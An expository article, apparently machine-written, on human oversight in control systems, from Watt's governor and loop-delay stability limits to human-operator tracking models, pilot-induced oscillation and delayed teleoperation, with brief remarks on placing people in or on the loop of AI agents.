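# Human oversight architectures in control systems, from feedback loops to AI agents

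## Feedback loops and the places a person can occupy in them

A control system measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target value, and acts on the difference. Thermostats, autopilots and chemical plants all work this way, and almost all of them involve a person, who may be at the wheel, at a screen, or in an office reading last week's log. A system's human oversight architecture is the arrangement that determines what this person sees, what they can change and how soon the change takes effect. Engineers have had to choose one since steam engines began to run without a person working the valve. They now have to choose one for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each step.

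### The governor and its faults

The centrifugal governor, which James Watt added to his steam engine in 1788, is the standard example of automatic control. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

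Engineers have general names for these parts. The engine is the plant, the thing being controlled. The balls are the sensor, and the valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. The speed the governor is meant to hold is the setpoint, and the difference between the setpoint and the actual speed is the error. A controller turns measurements into actions on the plant, and it can be a mechanism, a person, a program or an AI. Its gain is how strongly it reacts to a given error, which here is how far the valve closes for each extra turn per minute. Feedback means using the measured result of one action to choose the next. Watt's governor had no separate part for comparing the actual speed with the setpoint. The linkage set the valve opening according to the height of the balls, and the setpoint was the speed at which that opening suited the normal load.

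Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* lists three faults that became clear as governors spread in the early nineteenth century. Governors left a steady offset from the target speed, responded slowly to changes in load, and could "hunt", making the speed swing above and below the target without settling.

The offset follows from simple arithmetic. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, wrote the motion of such an engine in a form equivalent to

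M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

where v is the speed, V the setpoint, P the driving power, R the resistance of the load, M the inertia of the machine and F the gain. At a steady speed the left side is zero, so v = V + (P − R)/F. Suppose that a mill sheds some load, so that P exceeds R by 10 units, and that F is 5 units per turn per minute. The engine then settles 2 turns per minute too fast and stays there. Doubling F halves the offset but never removes it, because the valve stays partly closed only as long as the balls stay partly raised. Maxwell called such a device a moderator. He kept the name governor for a mechanism in which the error drives a further part that goes on tightening a brake for as long as the error lasts. That is integral action, and it brings the speed back to the setpoint exactly.

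Integral action made a different trouble worse. Maxwell observed that a disturbance to the machine can do four things: grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing with growing amplitude, or swing with shrinking amplitude. A loop is stable if every disturbance shrinks. For a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments, Maxwell found the exact condition:

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

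B is the inertia of the moving brake part, Y the viscous drag on it and G the strength of the brake. Raising G alone to get quicker regulation will eventually break the inequality. Jenkin had seen this happen when he adjusted his governor to act faster and faster. It went into what Maxwell called "a dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked along with it. The remedy was to increase Y by hanging a weight in thick liquid. Friction in the linkage could also cause hunting, and the problem was widespread. Chul-Goo Kang, in IEEE Control Systems Magazine (2016), reports that Britain had about 75,000 governors around the time of Maxwell's paper.

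### What automatic control did to people's jobs before 1945

The oldest feedback devices automated chores. Around 300 BC the Greek engineer Ctesibius built a water clock in which a float valve held the water level constant, so the clock kept time without anyone watching the level and without the wasteful overflow of earlier designs. Some nineteen centuries later Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch inventor at the English court, used a thermometer to operate the flue of a furnace and added screws for adjusting the temperature it held. The user no longer had to tend the draught but still chose the setpoint.

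Elmer Sperry's ship autopilot, from the years before the First World War, did the same to the helmsman. An outer loop sensed the ship's heading with a gyrocompass, while an inner loop controlled the electric motor that worked the steering engine. An experienced helmsman "meets the helm", easing the rudder back before the ship reaches its new heading so that it does not swing past, and Sperry built an "anticipator" to copy this skill. By the mid-1930s, Bissell writes, several airlines were using Sperry autopilots on long flights.

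The mathematics later applied to human controllers came from telephone engineering. In August 1927, on a Hudson River ferry, the Bell Labs engineer Harold Black realised that an amplifier would distort less if part of its output was fed back to oppose its input, although this would lower its gain. *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More* (Guarnieri, 2017) puts the improvement in a single amplifier at 100,000 to 1. Such a loop could also oscillate, and Black's colleague Harry Nyquist published a test for this in 1932. An engineer opens the loop, sends waves of different frequencies round it, and records how strong and how late each one comes back. Those measurements show whether the closed loop will be stable, without any equations for its parts. This matters for human controllers such as a helmsman, because an experimenter can measure a helmsman's responses but has no equation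 for them.

By then people were parts of large control systems. Before automation, an anti-aircraft battery had to detect an aircraft, measure its range, predict where it would be when the shell arrived, and aim the guns; Bissell notes that one such system could need up to 14 operators. Mindell (1995), in *Anti-aircraft fire control and the development of integrated systems at Sperry, 1925-40*, describes systems in which feedback devices and people closed the loops "at every level". According to *Analog Computers*, an unsigned web page on a Sperry gun computer, crew members turned handwheels to keep one mark lined up with another that the machine was moving, and so entered values that the machine already held. Each had the narrow job of a controller correcting a single error, with no say over where the guns pointed. Wartime engineers set out to automate this work. Bell Labs' M9 director,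 a machine for aiming anti-aircraft guns, was especially successful against German V-1 flying bombs, according to the Computer History Museum's *M9 Gun Director demonstration at Bell Labs*.

### Why a slow controller must act gently

Every feedback loop has a loop delay, τ, which is the time between a change in the plant and the controller's response taking effect. A person's reaction time and the time a signal needs to reach a distant machine both add to this delay.

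The simplest loop that shows what delay does is one that integrates its error: at each moment it moves the plant towards the setpoint at a speed proportional to the error. If e(t) is the error at time t and the response comes τ seconds late, then

de/dt = −ω_c e(t − τ)

The constant ω_c is the gain. In this loop it is also the crossover frequency, roughly the fastest rate of change that the loop can follow, in radians per second. To find the edge of stability, suppose that the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking, as e = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives

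ω sin(ωt) = ω_c [cos(ωt) cos(ωτ) + sin(ωt) sin(ωτ)]

The two sides can agree at every moment only if cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = ω_c sin(ωτ). The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2, and then ω = ω_c. So the loop is stable only while

ω_c × τ < π/2

and at the limit it oscillates with period 2π/ω_c, which equals 4τ.

At the stability limit, the delay is a quarter of a full oscillation. The strongest push is a response to the peak error, but it arrives as the plant is passing through the setpoint and pushes it in the direction it is already moving, so the plant swings just as far to the other side. With a shorter delay, the push arrives while there is still an error to oppose, and each swing is smaller than the last.

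Frazzoli (2010), in *Recitation 11*, a set of MIT course notes, derives the same limit using Nyquist's method. A delay of τ does not change a wave's size but makes it lag by an angle of ω_c × τ at the crossover frequency ω_c. The integrating loop already adds a lag of a quarter of a cycle, and a total lag of half a cycle inverts the correction, so the delay can add at most another quarter. Haugen and Lie (2013), in *Relaxed Ziegler-Nichols Closed Loop Tuning of PI Controllers*, simulated an integrating process with a delay of 1 second and found the limit at a gain of 1.57, which is π/2, with a period of 4.0 seconds. *Delay equations in biology* derives the same limit for a population that responds to a shortage of resources only after a lag. With a growth rate of 2 and a lag of 0.8, just past the limit, the population oscillates with a period of 3.31, close to four times the lag.

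A working loop's gain has to stay well below the level at which the loop becomes unstable. Haugen and Lie cite a range of 1.7 to 4 for the ratio of that level to the working gain, and the third column below uses 2.

| Loop delay τ | Gain ω_c at the limit (per second) | Workable gain, half the limit (per second) | Period of oscillation at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 7.9 | 3.9 | 0.8 s |
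| 1 s | 1.57 | 0.79 | 4 s |
| 10 s | 0.157 | 0.079 | 40 s |
| 10 min | 0.0026 | 0.0013 | 40 min |

A controller with a delay of 10 seconds can thus correct about 8% of the error per second, and one with a delay of 10 minutes about 8% per minute. Someone who has a 10-second delay but uses the gain that suits a 1-second delay is at five times the limit, and every correction makes the error worse. With gentle corrections, however, disturbances that come and go faster than the loop can follow pass through uncorrected. The 10-second controller can hold the level of a tank that drifts over an hour, but it can do nothing useful about a gust of wind that lasts five seconds.

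The π/2 limit applies to the integrating loop, and other plants have other limits. Frazzoli analyzes a plant that settles by itself, and with a 1-second delay that loop stays stable up to a crossover frequency of 2.03 radians per second. Anticipating, as the helmsman does, also lets a loop tolerate somewhat more delay. The rule also assumes that the plant keeps moving before the correction arrives. If the process stops and waits for its controller, delay slows it down but doesn't affect its stability.

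### Nested loops

A slow controller can govern a fast plant if a faster controller sits between them. In nested loops, the outer loop's output is the inner loop's setpoint. Sperry's autopilot had two loops, and an officer who ordered a new course closed a third around both. The Texaco refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, one of the first plants under computer control, used the same arrangement in 1959. Conventional controllers ran the individual loops, and a computer monitored and optimised them from outside.

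The delay rule applies to each loop with its own τ. Suppose an inner loop has a delay of 0.1 seconds and a person outside it takes 10 seconds to notice a change and respond. At half the limit, the inner loop can work at about 7.9 radians per second and the person at 0.079, a hundred times slower. The arrangement is stable because the person corrects only what changes slowly, such as the course. However, a fault in the inner loop can make it swing many times before the person's first correction arrives.

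Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that direct supervision has become impossible because autonomous systems now operate faster than people can react and their decisions are often hard to understand. The speed argument holds for the inner loop, but a person who is far too slow for that loop may still do well in an outer one if the harm they are there to prevent builds up slowly enough.

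### The places a person can hold

In the steam engine example, an attendant who watches the speed and turns the valve by hand is the controller, and their entire delay counts toward τ.

A person might instead share control with the governor, working a hand valve while the governor works its own. This can go wrong even when each would be safe alone. If both react to the same error with the same delay, their gains add, so two controllers each set to 60% of the stability limit have a combined gain of 120% of it.

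An attendant who sets the speed and leaves the valve to the governor is supervising from an outer loop, which engineers call supervisory control. The attendant sees the results and can change the setpoint or shut off the steam.

A person can also do all their work before the engine starts, by fitting a stop that keeps the valve from opening past a certain point. This removes their delay from the loop, but the stop protects only against dangers they foresaw. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) call this control by design and find it in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive relies heavily on testing before use. It also provides for unforeseen situations, in which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should ask for further human input or break off.

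The last place a person can occupy is after the event. An engineer who reads the log and adjusts the governor for the next run also closes a loop, with a delay of days. This loop can correct a recurring fault, but too late to prevent the damage it has already done.

A person is "in the loop" if nothing happens without their action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself and they can intervene. If an attendant in the loop falls asleep, the valve stops moving, though the engine may keep running, whereas if the attendant is on the loop, the governor carries on as before. Someone who must approve each step of an AI agent's work is in the loop, and a pilot watching an autopilot is on it. People who set limits beforehand or review the results afterwards are neither in nor on the loop while the machine runs. A person in the loop delays every action, while a person on the loop delays only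 the response when something goes wrong.

A person in the loop does not necessarily think about what they approve. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's remark, made in international talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little if any judgment. The United States was arguing against a strict requirement of human control, but the observation is valid regardless of its motive.

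Liu and Xu would choose a person's place in the loop according to risk. An AI system could do data entry on its own, moderate content under human supervision, and only assist in surgery or the use of weapons, where a human would make the final decision. The delay rule also takes speed into account. If a surgical robot needs a correction within a tenth of a second and the surgeon takes a second to respond, the surgeon can decide where to cut, but a faster loop has to hold the blade steady.

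## The person as the controller

To apply the delay rule to a loop that a person closes by hand, engineers first had to measure that person's delay and gain.

In 1930 W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan wrote that a mathematical study of piloted flight was almost impossible, because a pilot who followed one set of laws in one aircraft would change methods in the next. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a report for NATO, McRuer and Krendel (1974) trace the first measurements of human controllers to Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer who studied the aiming of a power-driven gun in wartime England. Tustin hoped that gunners would respond to error in a roughly linear way, with double the error producing double the response, so that he could apply the existing theory of automatic gun control to people. He divided what the gunner did into a part that a linear rule could reproduce and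 a leftover part, the remnant.

### The tracking task

The standard experiment after Tustin was the compensatory tracking task. A screen shows the operator only the error between a wandering target and the output of the plant. The operator moves a stick to cancel the error and cannot tell whether the target or the plant's output moved. The target's movements look random, so the operator cannot anticipate them. A computer simulates the plant, so the experimenter can change it without changing the screen or the stick.

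McRuer and Krendel's main subject was a professional instructor pilot, highly trained on these tasks, who held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. They measured the pilot's delay by sliding the record of the stick's movement along the record of the error until the two matched. When the stick set the plant's velocity, the records had nearly the same shape but were 0.14 seconds apart. With other plants, they had to transform one record before the two would match.

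| What the stick sets | A system of this kind | What the stick movement follows | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | An aircraft whose computer holds any attitude the pilot commands | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |
| Velocity | The heading of a car at moderate speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Velocity, in a plant that drifts away by itself | An aircraft that slowly tightens its own turn | The error itself | 0.07 s |
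| Acceleration | The attitude of a spacecraft with its damper off | The rate at which the error changes | 0.43 s |

The figure for position control comes from a different subject, a relatively untrained non-pilot, so it doesn't show that position control is slower than velocity control. McRuer and Krendel leave it out of their summary of delays. The other figures come from the one instructor pilot and were matched by eye, so they are weak evidence for exact values. The gap between velocity and acceleration control is better supported. Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017), in *Visuo‐manual tracking*, fitted delays to the joystick movements of 12 people and found averages of 0.11 seconds for velocity control and 0.19 seconds for acceleration control.

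The operator's delay also depends on how demanding the task is. It shrinks by about 0.08 seconds for every radian per second added to the frequency range of the target's movements, and McRuer and Krendel attribute most of this decrease to tenser muscles.

### The crossover model

The operator behaves differently with each plant, yet the operator and the plant together behave in much the same way every time. If the plant simply copies the stick, the person integrates the error. If the plant integrates once, as in velocity control, the person only scales the error. If it integrates twice, the person responds to the error's rate of change, which undoes one of the integrations. In each case the combination integrates the error once, after a delay. This is the crossover model:

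Y_p(jω) × Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p describes how the person changes the size and timing of a wave of frequency ω, and Y_c does the same for the plant. j is the square root of −1, used so that one number can represent both a size and a shift in timing. Dividing by jω means integrating, and e^(−jωτ) is a delay of τ seconds. With a fixed setpoint, this is the integrating loop of the previous section, so it has the same stability limit, ω_c × τ < π/2. The model is named after ω_c because the approximation holds near that frequency. Measured behaviour departs from the model at much lower and much higher frequencies, usually with little effect on stability.

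Skilled operators keep the crossover frequency, ω_c, steady when the experimenter changes the plant's gain. If the stick becomes twice as sensitive, they move it half as far. But when the frequency of the target's movements approaches about 80% of ω_c, operators lower their gain, because responding more strongly would increase the error.

How close do people come to the limit? The phase margin is the extra lag, at the crossover frequency, that would bring the loop to the edge of stability:

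φ = π/2 − ω_c τ

McRuer and Krendel fitted the model to averaged frequency measurements, which give somewhat different delays from the records matched by eye. For velocity control, the easy plant, the fit is ω_c = 4.75 radians per second and τ = 0.18 seconds. Their product is 0.86, which leaves a margin of 0.72 radians, or 41 degrees. For acceleration control, the hard plant, ω_c = 3.25 and τ = 0.33, so the product is 1.07 and the margin falls to 0.50 radians, or 29 degrees, even though the operator is responding more slowly. The operator has to slow down because the easy plant's crossover frequency combined with the hard plant's delay would give a product of 1.57, almost exactly the stability limit.

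Slowing down costs accuracy. At low frequencies the error is about ω/ω_c times the target's movement. Averaging the square of this over all frequencies up to ω_i, the fastest in the target, gives

mean squared error / mean squared target movement ≈ (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)²

For a target that moves no faster than 1 radian per second, the typical error is about 12% of the target's movement with the easy plant and 18% with the hard one.

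If a plant diverges from its setpoint so fast that the error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less time than the operator's delay, the operator cannot control it at any gain. Experimenters turned this limit into a test. They speed up the divergence until the operator loses control, then calculate the delay from the rate at that moment. Laboratories have used the test to study the effects of alcohol, heat, fatigue and long bed rest.

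Experimenters can use the same unstable plant to measure how much attention a task takes. In one experiment described by McRuer and Krendel, pilots did a main tracking task while also holding an unstable plant steady. The second task automatically became harder when the error on the main task was small and easier when it was large. The difficulty at which it settled measured the pilot's spare capacity. To estimate the load of controlling several things at once, McRuer and Krendel multiply the spare fractions. If pitch and roll would each leave 70% free, the two together leave 49%. A person busy closing a fast loop therefore has less capacity to notice that something else has gone wrong.

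### Pilot-induced oscillation

Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives the extra delay a loop can tolerate. In the example above, this is about 0.15 seconds for both plants. An aircraft's computers and actuators can add that much delay. Unless the pilot then reduces gain, a pilot-induced oscillation begins, with a period of about 1.3 seconds for the easy plant and 1.9 seconds for the hard one.

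The delay can also grow during the event. When the pilot makes large, fast stick movements, the control surface can reach its maximum speed and lag behind the stick.

In *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a US advisory report, the National Research Council prefers the broader term "aircraft-pilot coupling" for unwanted motions that arise from an abnormal interaction between the aircraft and the pilot. These range from a brief, easily corrected bobble to the loss of the aircraft. According to the council, a severe oscillation can happen even to the best and most well-adapted pilot. Its committee believed that in most of the severe events investigators had blamed on pilot error, the coupling had misled the pilot into making matters worse. An analyst can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but the pilot usually has no time to find the answer and carry it out.

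Such a fault can stay hidden for a long time. A NASA survey, *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, attributes severe events to a combination of the aircraft's dynamics, the pilot's pattern of behaviour and a trigger. The crossover model explains why the trigger matters. A pilot who corrects gently has a low ω_c and plenty of margin, even in a badly designed aircraft. If a gust just above the runway makes the same pilot tighten control, the margin disappears. The National Research Council found that the requirements of the time neither ruled out these events nor ensured that anyone would recognise them.

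### The remnant and intermittent control

The linear model never reproduces everything an operator does, and the part it misses is called the remnant. To isolate it, experimenters build the target's movement from a few known frequencies and look for stick movement at other frequencies, which a linear response cannot produce. McRuer and Krendel report that the remnant grows with the error and is larger when the operator has to respond to the error's rate of change. A little of it remains even when the target is still. They concluded that it comes mainly from random variation in the operator's gain and delay, and for most calculations they treat it as noise added to what the operator sees.

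A rival explanation is that people control intermittently rather than continuously. In the 1940s the psychologists Kenneth Craik and Margaret Vince found that when a target jumped twice in quick succession, people responded late to the second jump. They proposed that a person plans a short movement, carries it out without using feedback, and then looks again, repeating this cycle two or three times a second.

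van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013), in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, tested whether this also holds when the plant needs constant attention. Thirteen people used a joystick to follow a dot that jumped once and then again after an interval of between 0.05 and 4 seconds. The first response delayed the second if the jumps were less than about 0.25 seconds apart in position control, 0.35 in velocity control and 0.55 in acceleration control. In velocity and acceleration control this happened only when the second jump reversed the direction of the first. *Interfacing sensory input with motor output* extends the finding to movements of the whole body, with a small number of participants.

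Gollee and colleagues then asked whether intermittent control could account for the remnant. Their 12 participants held a dot steady against a disturbance made of 100 known frequencies. A continuous linear model without noise generated 35% to 48% of the power in the joystick signal in three conditions, but only 8% in a fourth, where participants had to wait as long as possible before intervening. Adding noise raised the figure to at least 95% in every condition, but the researchers had calculated that noise from the remnant, using 100 parameters. An intermittent model without noise, which used new feedback only when its prediction error exceeded a set threshold, generated 77% to 87%.

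The intermittent model needed only three parameters for its timing and thresholds, although the researchers also readjusted its other settings to improve the fit. The noise model still matched the data more closely. The intermittent account has the advantage that its thresholds changed sensibly with the instructions, whereas the noise had to change in ways that ordinary physiological noise does not. The older data are also compatible with it. McRuer and Krendel found no sign of regular sampling in the remnant, but in the intermittent account people sample irregularly. They also noticed that stick movements became pulse-like in acceleration control.

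If people do work this way, the crossover model's τ is an average, and some responses come much later. When a plant reverses twice within half a second, the operator may still be completing an earlier movement.

### Prediction, strategy and sudden change

The compensatory task deliberately prevents people from using their ability to anticipate. When a display shows the target and the plant separately, an operator can respond to the target directly and make up for some of the delay. If the target moves in a regular wave, the lag almost disappears. In one experiment that McRuer and Krendel reproduce, the operator kept producing a similar wave after the screen went blank, though it drifted out of step. The delay limit therefore applies fully to surprises but much less to changes an operator can anticipate, such as a bend that a driver can see ahead.

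MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, a set of lecture slides, lists other limits. The crossover model treats the person as a black box, assumes perfect attention and cannot represent a change of strategy. The later optimal control model includes some strategy. In it the operator estimates the state of the plant from delayed and noisy observations, predicts forward to the present, and chooses the movements that minimise

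J = ∫ (A u² + B e²) dt

where u is control effort and e is error. A pilot carrying passengers might weight A heavily and accept a larger error for a smoother ride. The price is a larger number of parameters to fit. Other successors model the senses and muscles separately, or use fuzzy logic and neural networks, as Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022), in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*, describe.

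These models mostly do not cover planning and judgement. The engineer Jens Rasmussen divided human behaviour into three kinds: skill-based, which is continuous control; rule-based, which follows stored rules; and knowledge-based, which deals with unfamiliar situations. Scibilia and colleagues place the traditional control models mainly in the first group. Such a model can predict how closely a pilot will hold the approach path, but not whether the pilot will decide to abandon the landing.

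The measured delays are also close to the best anyone should expect, because McRuer and Krendel's data come from well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention in comfortable conditions. The experiments did not test people who were bored or who had to take over after an hour of watching a machine do the work.

Finally, the model assumes that the plant stays the same, and it describes averages over at least 5 to 10 seconds, so it doesn't cover the first moments after a failure. Suppose a spacecraft's damper fails, so that a stick that used to set velocity now sets acceleration. If the pilot keeps responding only to the error, the loop is unstable at any gain until the pilot notices the change and also starts responding to how fast the error is moving.

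## Controlling a machine at a distance

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a machine that is too far away or too dangerous to touch. Commands and pictures take time to travel, so distance can add whole seconds to the operator's own delay, whereas an aircraft's computers can add a tenth of a second or more to a pilot's.

### The hand controller and the remote arm

Modern teleoperation began in the 1940s with Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory, who wanted to let people handle radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. The operator ran the motors of his first manipulators with an array of on-off switches. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, describes these machines as slow and awkward because the operator could feel nothing. Goertz then joined pairs of matching arms with gears, linkages and cables. The operator moved one arm,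 the hand controller, and the remote arm copied it on the other side of the wall. The same linkage carried forces back, so the operator could feel the gripper close on an object. Older texts call the two arms master and slave.

Cables kept the operator close to the work. Later, electric motors replaced the cables and television replaced the window in the wall. The two arms could then be any distance apart and no longer had to match. Engineers could also choose how the machine responded to a hand movement. For example, a surgeon can move a hand several centimetres to move an instrument one centimetre. A clutch can disconnect the arms while the operator brings the hand controller back to a comfortable position, much as people lift a computer mouse to reposition it.

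In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, Pennington (1983) had people at a NASA laboratory use a simulated five-joint arm to put a probe into a series of holes. They sometimes turned each joint separately and sometimes commanded the movement of the probe itself, such as "forward", while a computer worked out the joint angles. The task generally took two to three times as long when they turned the joints separately, even with no delay, because turning any joint both shifted and tilted the probe.

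A camera's flat picture gives the operator little sense of depth and shows nothing outside the frame. In *Working From Home*, a history of displays for remote robots, Haugo (2018) mentions a robot that got stuck on a metal rod while searching the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001. Its operator could not tell from the video what was holding it.

### Move and wait

A radio signal takes five or six seconds to travel to the Moon and back through relay satellites. Untethered underwater vehicles communicate by sound, and each kilometre of distance adds more than a second to the round trip.

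Suppose the delay is 3.5 seconds and the operator starts moving the arm towards a block. The picture stays still for that long. When the arm appears over the block, the operator stops, but the real arm has already travelled for another 3.5 seconds and is well past it. The correction back will overshoot in the same way. The operator can steer continuously and safely only by following the delay rule. With 0.2 seconds added for the operator's own reaction, the loop is stable up to a gain of 0.42 per second. Half of that is workable, so the operator could correct about a fifth of the error each second.

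*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) reports the first experiment on remote manipulation with delayed feedback, done at MIT with a simple gripper and delays of up to about 3 seconds. Without any prompting, most operators in Ferrell's experiments made a move without feedback, held still until the picture caught up, and then made the next move. In this move-and-wait strategy, the arm stands still while the information travels, so the delay slows the work but does not make control unstable.

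The strategy also made performance predictable. Ferrell found that he could calculate the time a task would take with delay from the length of the delay, the time the task took without it, and the number of separate moves it needed. In its simplest form the calculation is

T = T₀ + N(τ + t_r)

where T₀ is the time without delay, N the number of waits, τ the delay and t_r the time the operator takes to react after each wait. Take a task that needs 5 seconds without delay and six waits with it. If τ is 3.5 seconds and t_r is 0.2 seconds, then

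T = 5 + 6 × 3.7 = 27.2 seconds

and for 21 of those seconds the operator is only waiting for the picture. With a delay of 6 seconds, the same task takes about 42 seconds.

Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the task's precision, measured as the distance to be covered divided by the error allowed at the end. One would expect this if each blind move misses by a fixed fraction of its own length. If that fraction is a tenth, a 10-centimetre reach ends about 1 centimetre from the target, and the correction ends about 1 millimetre from it. Each tenfold gain in precision then requires one more move and one more wait.

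Ferrell's gripper could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether Ferrell's results held for an arm that could move and turn freely in space, with six joint motions plus a gripper. Black delayed the camera picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video machine and running the tape at 7.5 inches per second to a second machine 26.25 inches away. Three students who had never used such an arm practised for 4.5 hours and then did three tasks: stacking one block on another, moving a peg from one hole to another, and fitting a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easy and a precise version. Half of the 360 trials had the delay.

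All three students adopted move and wait, again without instruction. Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black calls the factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different factor. Average completion time rose almost linearly with the average number of waits. This is partly arithmetic, because each wait lasted at least 3.5 seconds and waiting took up a large share of the total time. Where the waits occurred is more informative. With the delay, final positioning took a larger share of the total time and carrying the object took a smaller one. In the plate task, the size of the hole made a clear difference with the delay but little difference without it.

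Delay also made depth harder to judge. Without a delay, the students made up for the flat picture by wiggling the arm around the target until they could tell how far away it was. With a 3.5-second delay, they couldn't do this, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. Waiting was also tiring. The arm copied the position of the hand, so the hand had to stay still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could move it. Black recommended a brake to hold the controller in place.

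Black tested only one length of delay, so the experiment cannot show how completion time grows with delay. Pennington tested delays of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds on four people, and completion time rose linearly with the delay, as the formula predicts. Accuracy did not change. Pennington had told the participants that accuracy mattered more than speed, and they took longer to maintain it.

The operators had already given up continuous control at a delay of 0.25 seconds, the shortest tested. This fits McRuer and Krendel's measurements of trained operators, in which about 0.15 seconds of extra delay used up the whole margin of stability.

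### Driving and surgery

Move and wait works only if the task does not change while the operator waits. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, and its remote driver cannot pause it mid-bend to see the effect of the last steering movement.

The crossover model gives a rough estimate of how much a link's delay degrades control. For an easy plant such as a car's heading, a link that adds 0.3 seconds raises a trained operator's delay from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. At the old gain, this puts ω_c × τ at 2.3, well beyond the stability limit, and the car would weave from side to side in growing swings. To restore the old safety margin, the driver has to lower the crossover frequency from 4.75 to about 1.8 radians per second. For disturbances no faster than 1 radian per second, this raises the typical error from 12% of the disturbance to 32%.

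Slowing the car helps because the driver then reaches the same bends less often. To keep the same accuracy and margin as before, the driver has to reduce speed in proportion to the rise in delay, from 50 to about 19 kilometres per hour. A driver who can see the bend coming will do better than this, but one who has to correct a skid will not. The Soviet operators who drove the lunar rover Lunokhod 1 from Earth in 1970 could stop it whenever they liked. Haugo quotes a later report that its progress was "slow but steady".

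Remote surgery can tolerate some delay because most tissue stays where it is, but a bleeding vessel needs attention at once. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a round-trip delay of 155 milliseconds and no force feedback. A Canadian programme then linked two hospitals more than 400 kilometres apart, with a delay of about 140 milliseconds, and its surgeons carried out 22 operations without a major complication. A surgical team stood beside the patient throughout.

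*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* puts the delay at which teleoperation breaks down at between 1.5 and 2 seconds. Twelve men steered a robot arm through a course of eight gates under added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause, which kept them on the path but took longer. When the researchers prevented pausing by giving participants 90 seconds and a beep for each gate, errors kept rising with delay and some people could not finish. This is good evidence that the pauses had been protecting accuracy.

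The threshold is less certain. The video link already had a delay of a quarter to half a second before the researchers added any, so the true figure is higher than the one they give. The robot was also an industrial arm, and the participants were not operating on anything. Pennington's participants changed strategy at a sixth of the threshold delay in a task that required careful alignment, which suggests that a threshold found on one task and machine is a poor guide to the threshold on another.

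### Force feedback under delay

Operators work better when they can feel what the arm is touching. Black had switched force feedback off, and the students sometimes pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it jammed, then waited through several delays to find out why it would not move. But force feedback over a delayed link can make the arm shake violently.

The simplest way to provide force feedback is to make the hand controller and the remote arm follow each other. Motors push each towards the position of the other, as if a spring and a damper joined them. When the remote arm meets a wall, the hand controller moves ahead of it, the imaginary spring stretches, and the operator feels a pull. The alternative is to measure the force at the tip of the remote arm and reproduce it at the hand. This feels clearer because the operator no longer has to work against the remote arm's weight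 and friction. It is also less stable, because a tiny hand movement against a hard surface produces a large force in return.

A real spring gives back only the energy that someone puts into it. A delayed one gives back more. Suppose the hand moves in and out as x = A sin(ωt), and the force pushing back is K times the position the hand had τ seconds ago, where K is the stiffness and τ the round-trip delay. On the way in, the force is too weak, because it belongs to an earlier, shallower position. On the way out it is too strong. Adding up force times movement over one cycle gives the energy that the hand gains:

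E = πKA² sin(ωτ)

With no delay, the energy added per cycle is zero. With a short delay it is positive, and each swing is larger than the last unless something absorbs the energy. A damper of strength D absorbs πDωA² per cycle. Because sin(ωτ) is never more than ωτ, the damper absorbs more energy than the delay adds at every frequency if D is greater than Kτ.

Engineers call a system passive if it can never give out more energy than it has taken in. Passive parts remain stable when connected to each other, which is useful because the designer of a remote arm cannot know in advance what it will touch. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, two arms that follow each other over a constant delay each need damping greater than K(τ₁ + τ₂)/2, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the delays in the two directions. Together, the two ends then supply the same Kτ of damping as in the simple case.

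The operator feels that damping as drag. A fairly soft link might pull with 5 newtons for each centimetre of stretch, so that K is 500 newtons per metre. With a round trip of 0.2 seconds, each end then needs a damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre, and moving the hand through empty space at 20 centimetres per second takes at least 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. With Black's delay of 3.5 seconds, the same movement would take 175 newtons, about the weight of an 18-kilogram suitcase. A softer spring needs less damping, but it makes a hard wall feel soft.

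Wave variables are a way round the fixed damping. Instead of sending velocity ẋ and force F directly, each end sends a mixture of the two:

u = (bẋ + F)/√(2b) and v = (bẋ − F)/√(2b)

The wave u travels out to the remote arm and v travels back. The power entering the link, ẋF, equals ½u² − ½v², so each wave carries its own energy. A delay only stores that energy for a while, as a long rope does when someone shakes one end. The link therefore remains passive however long the delay is.

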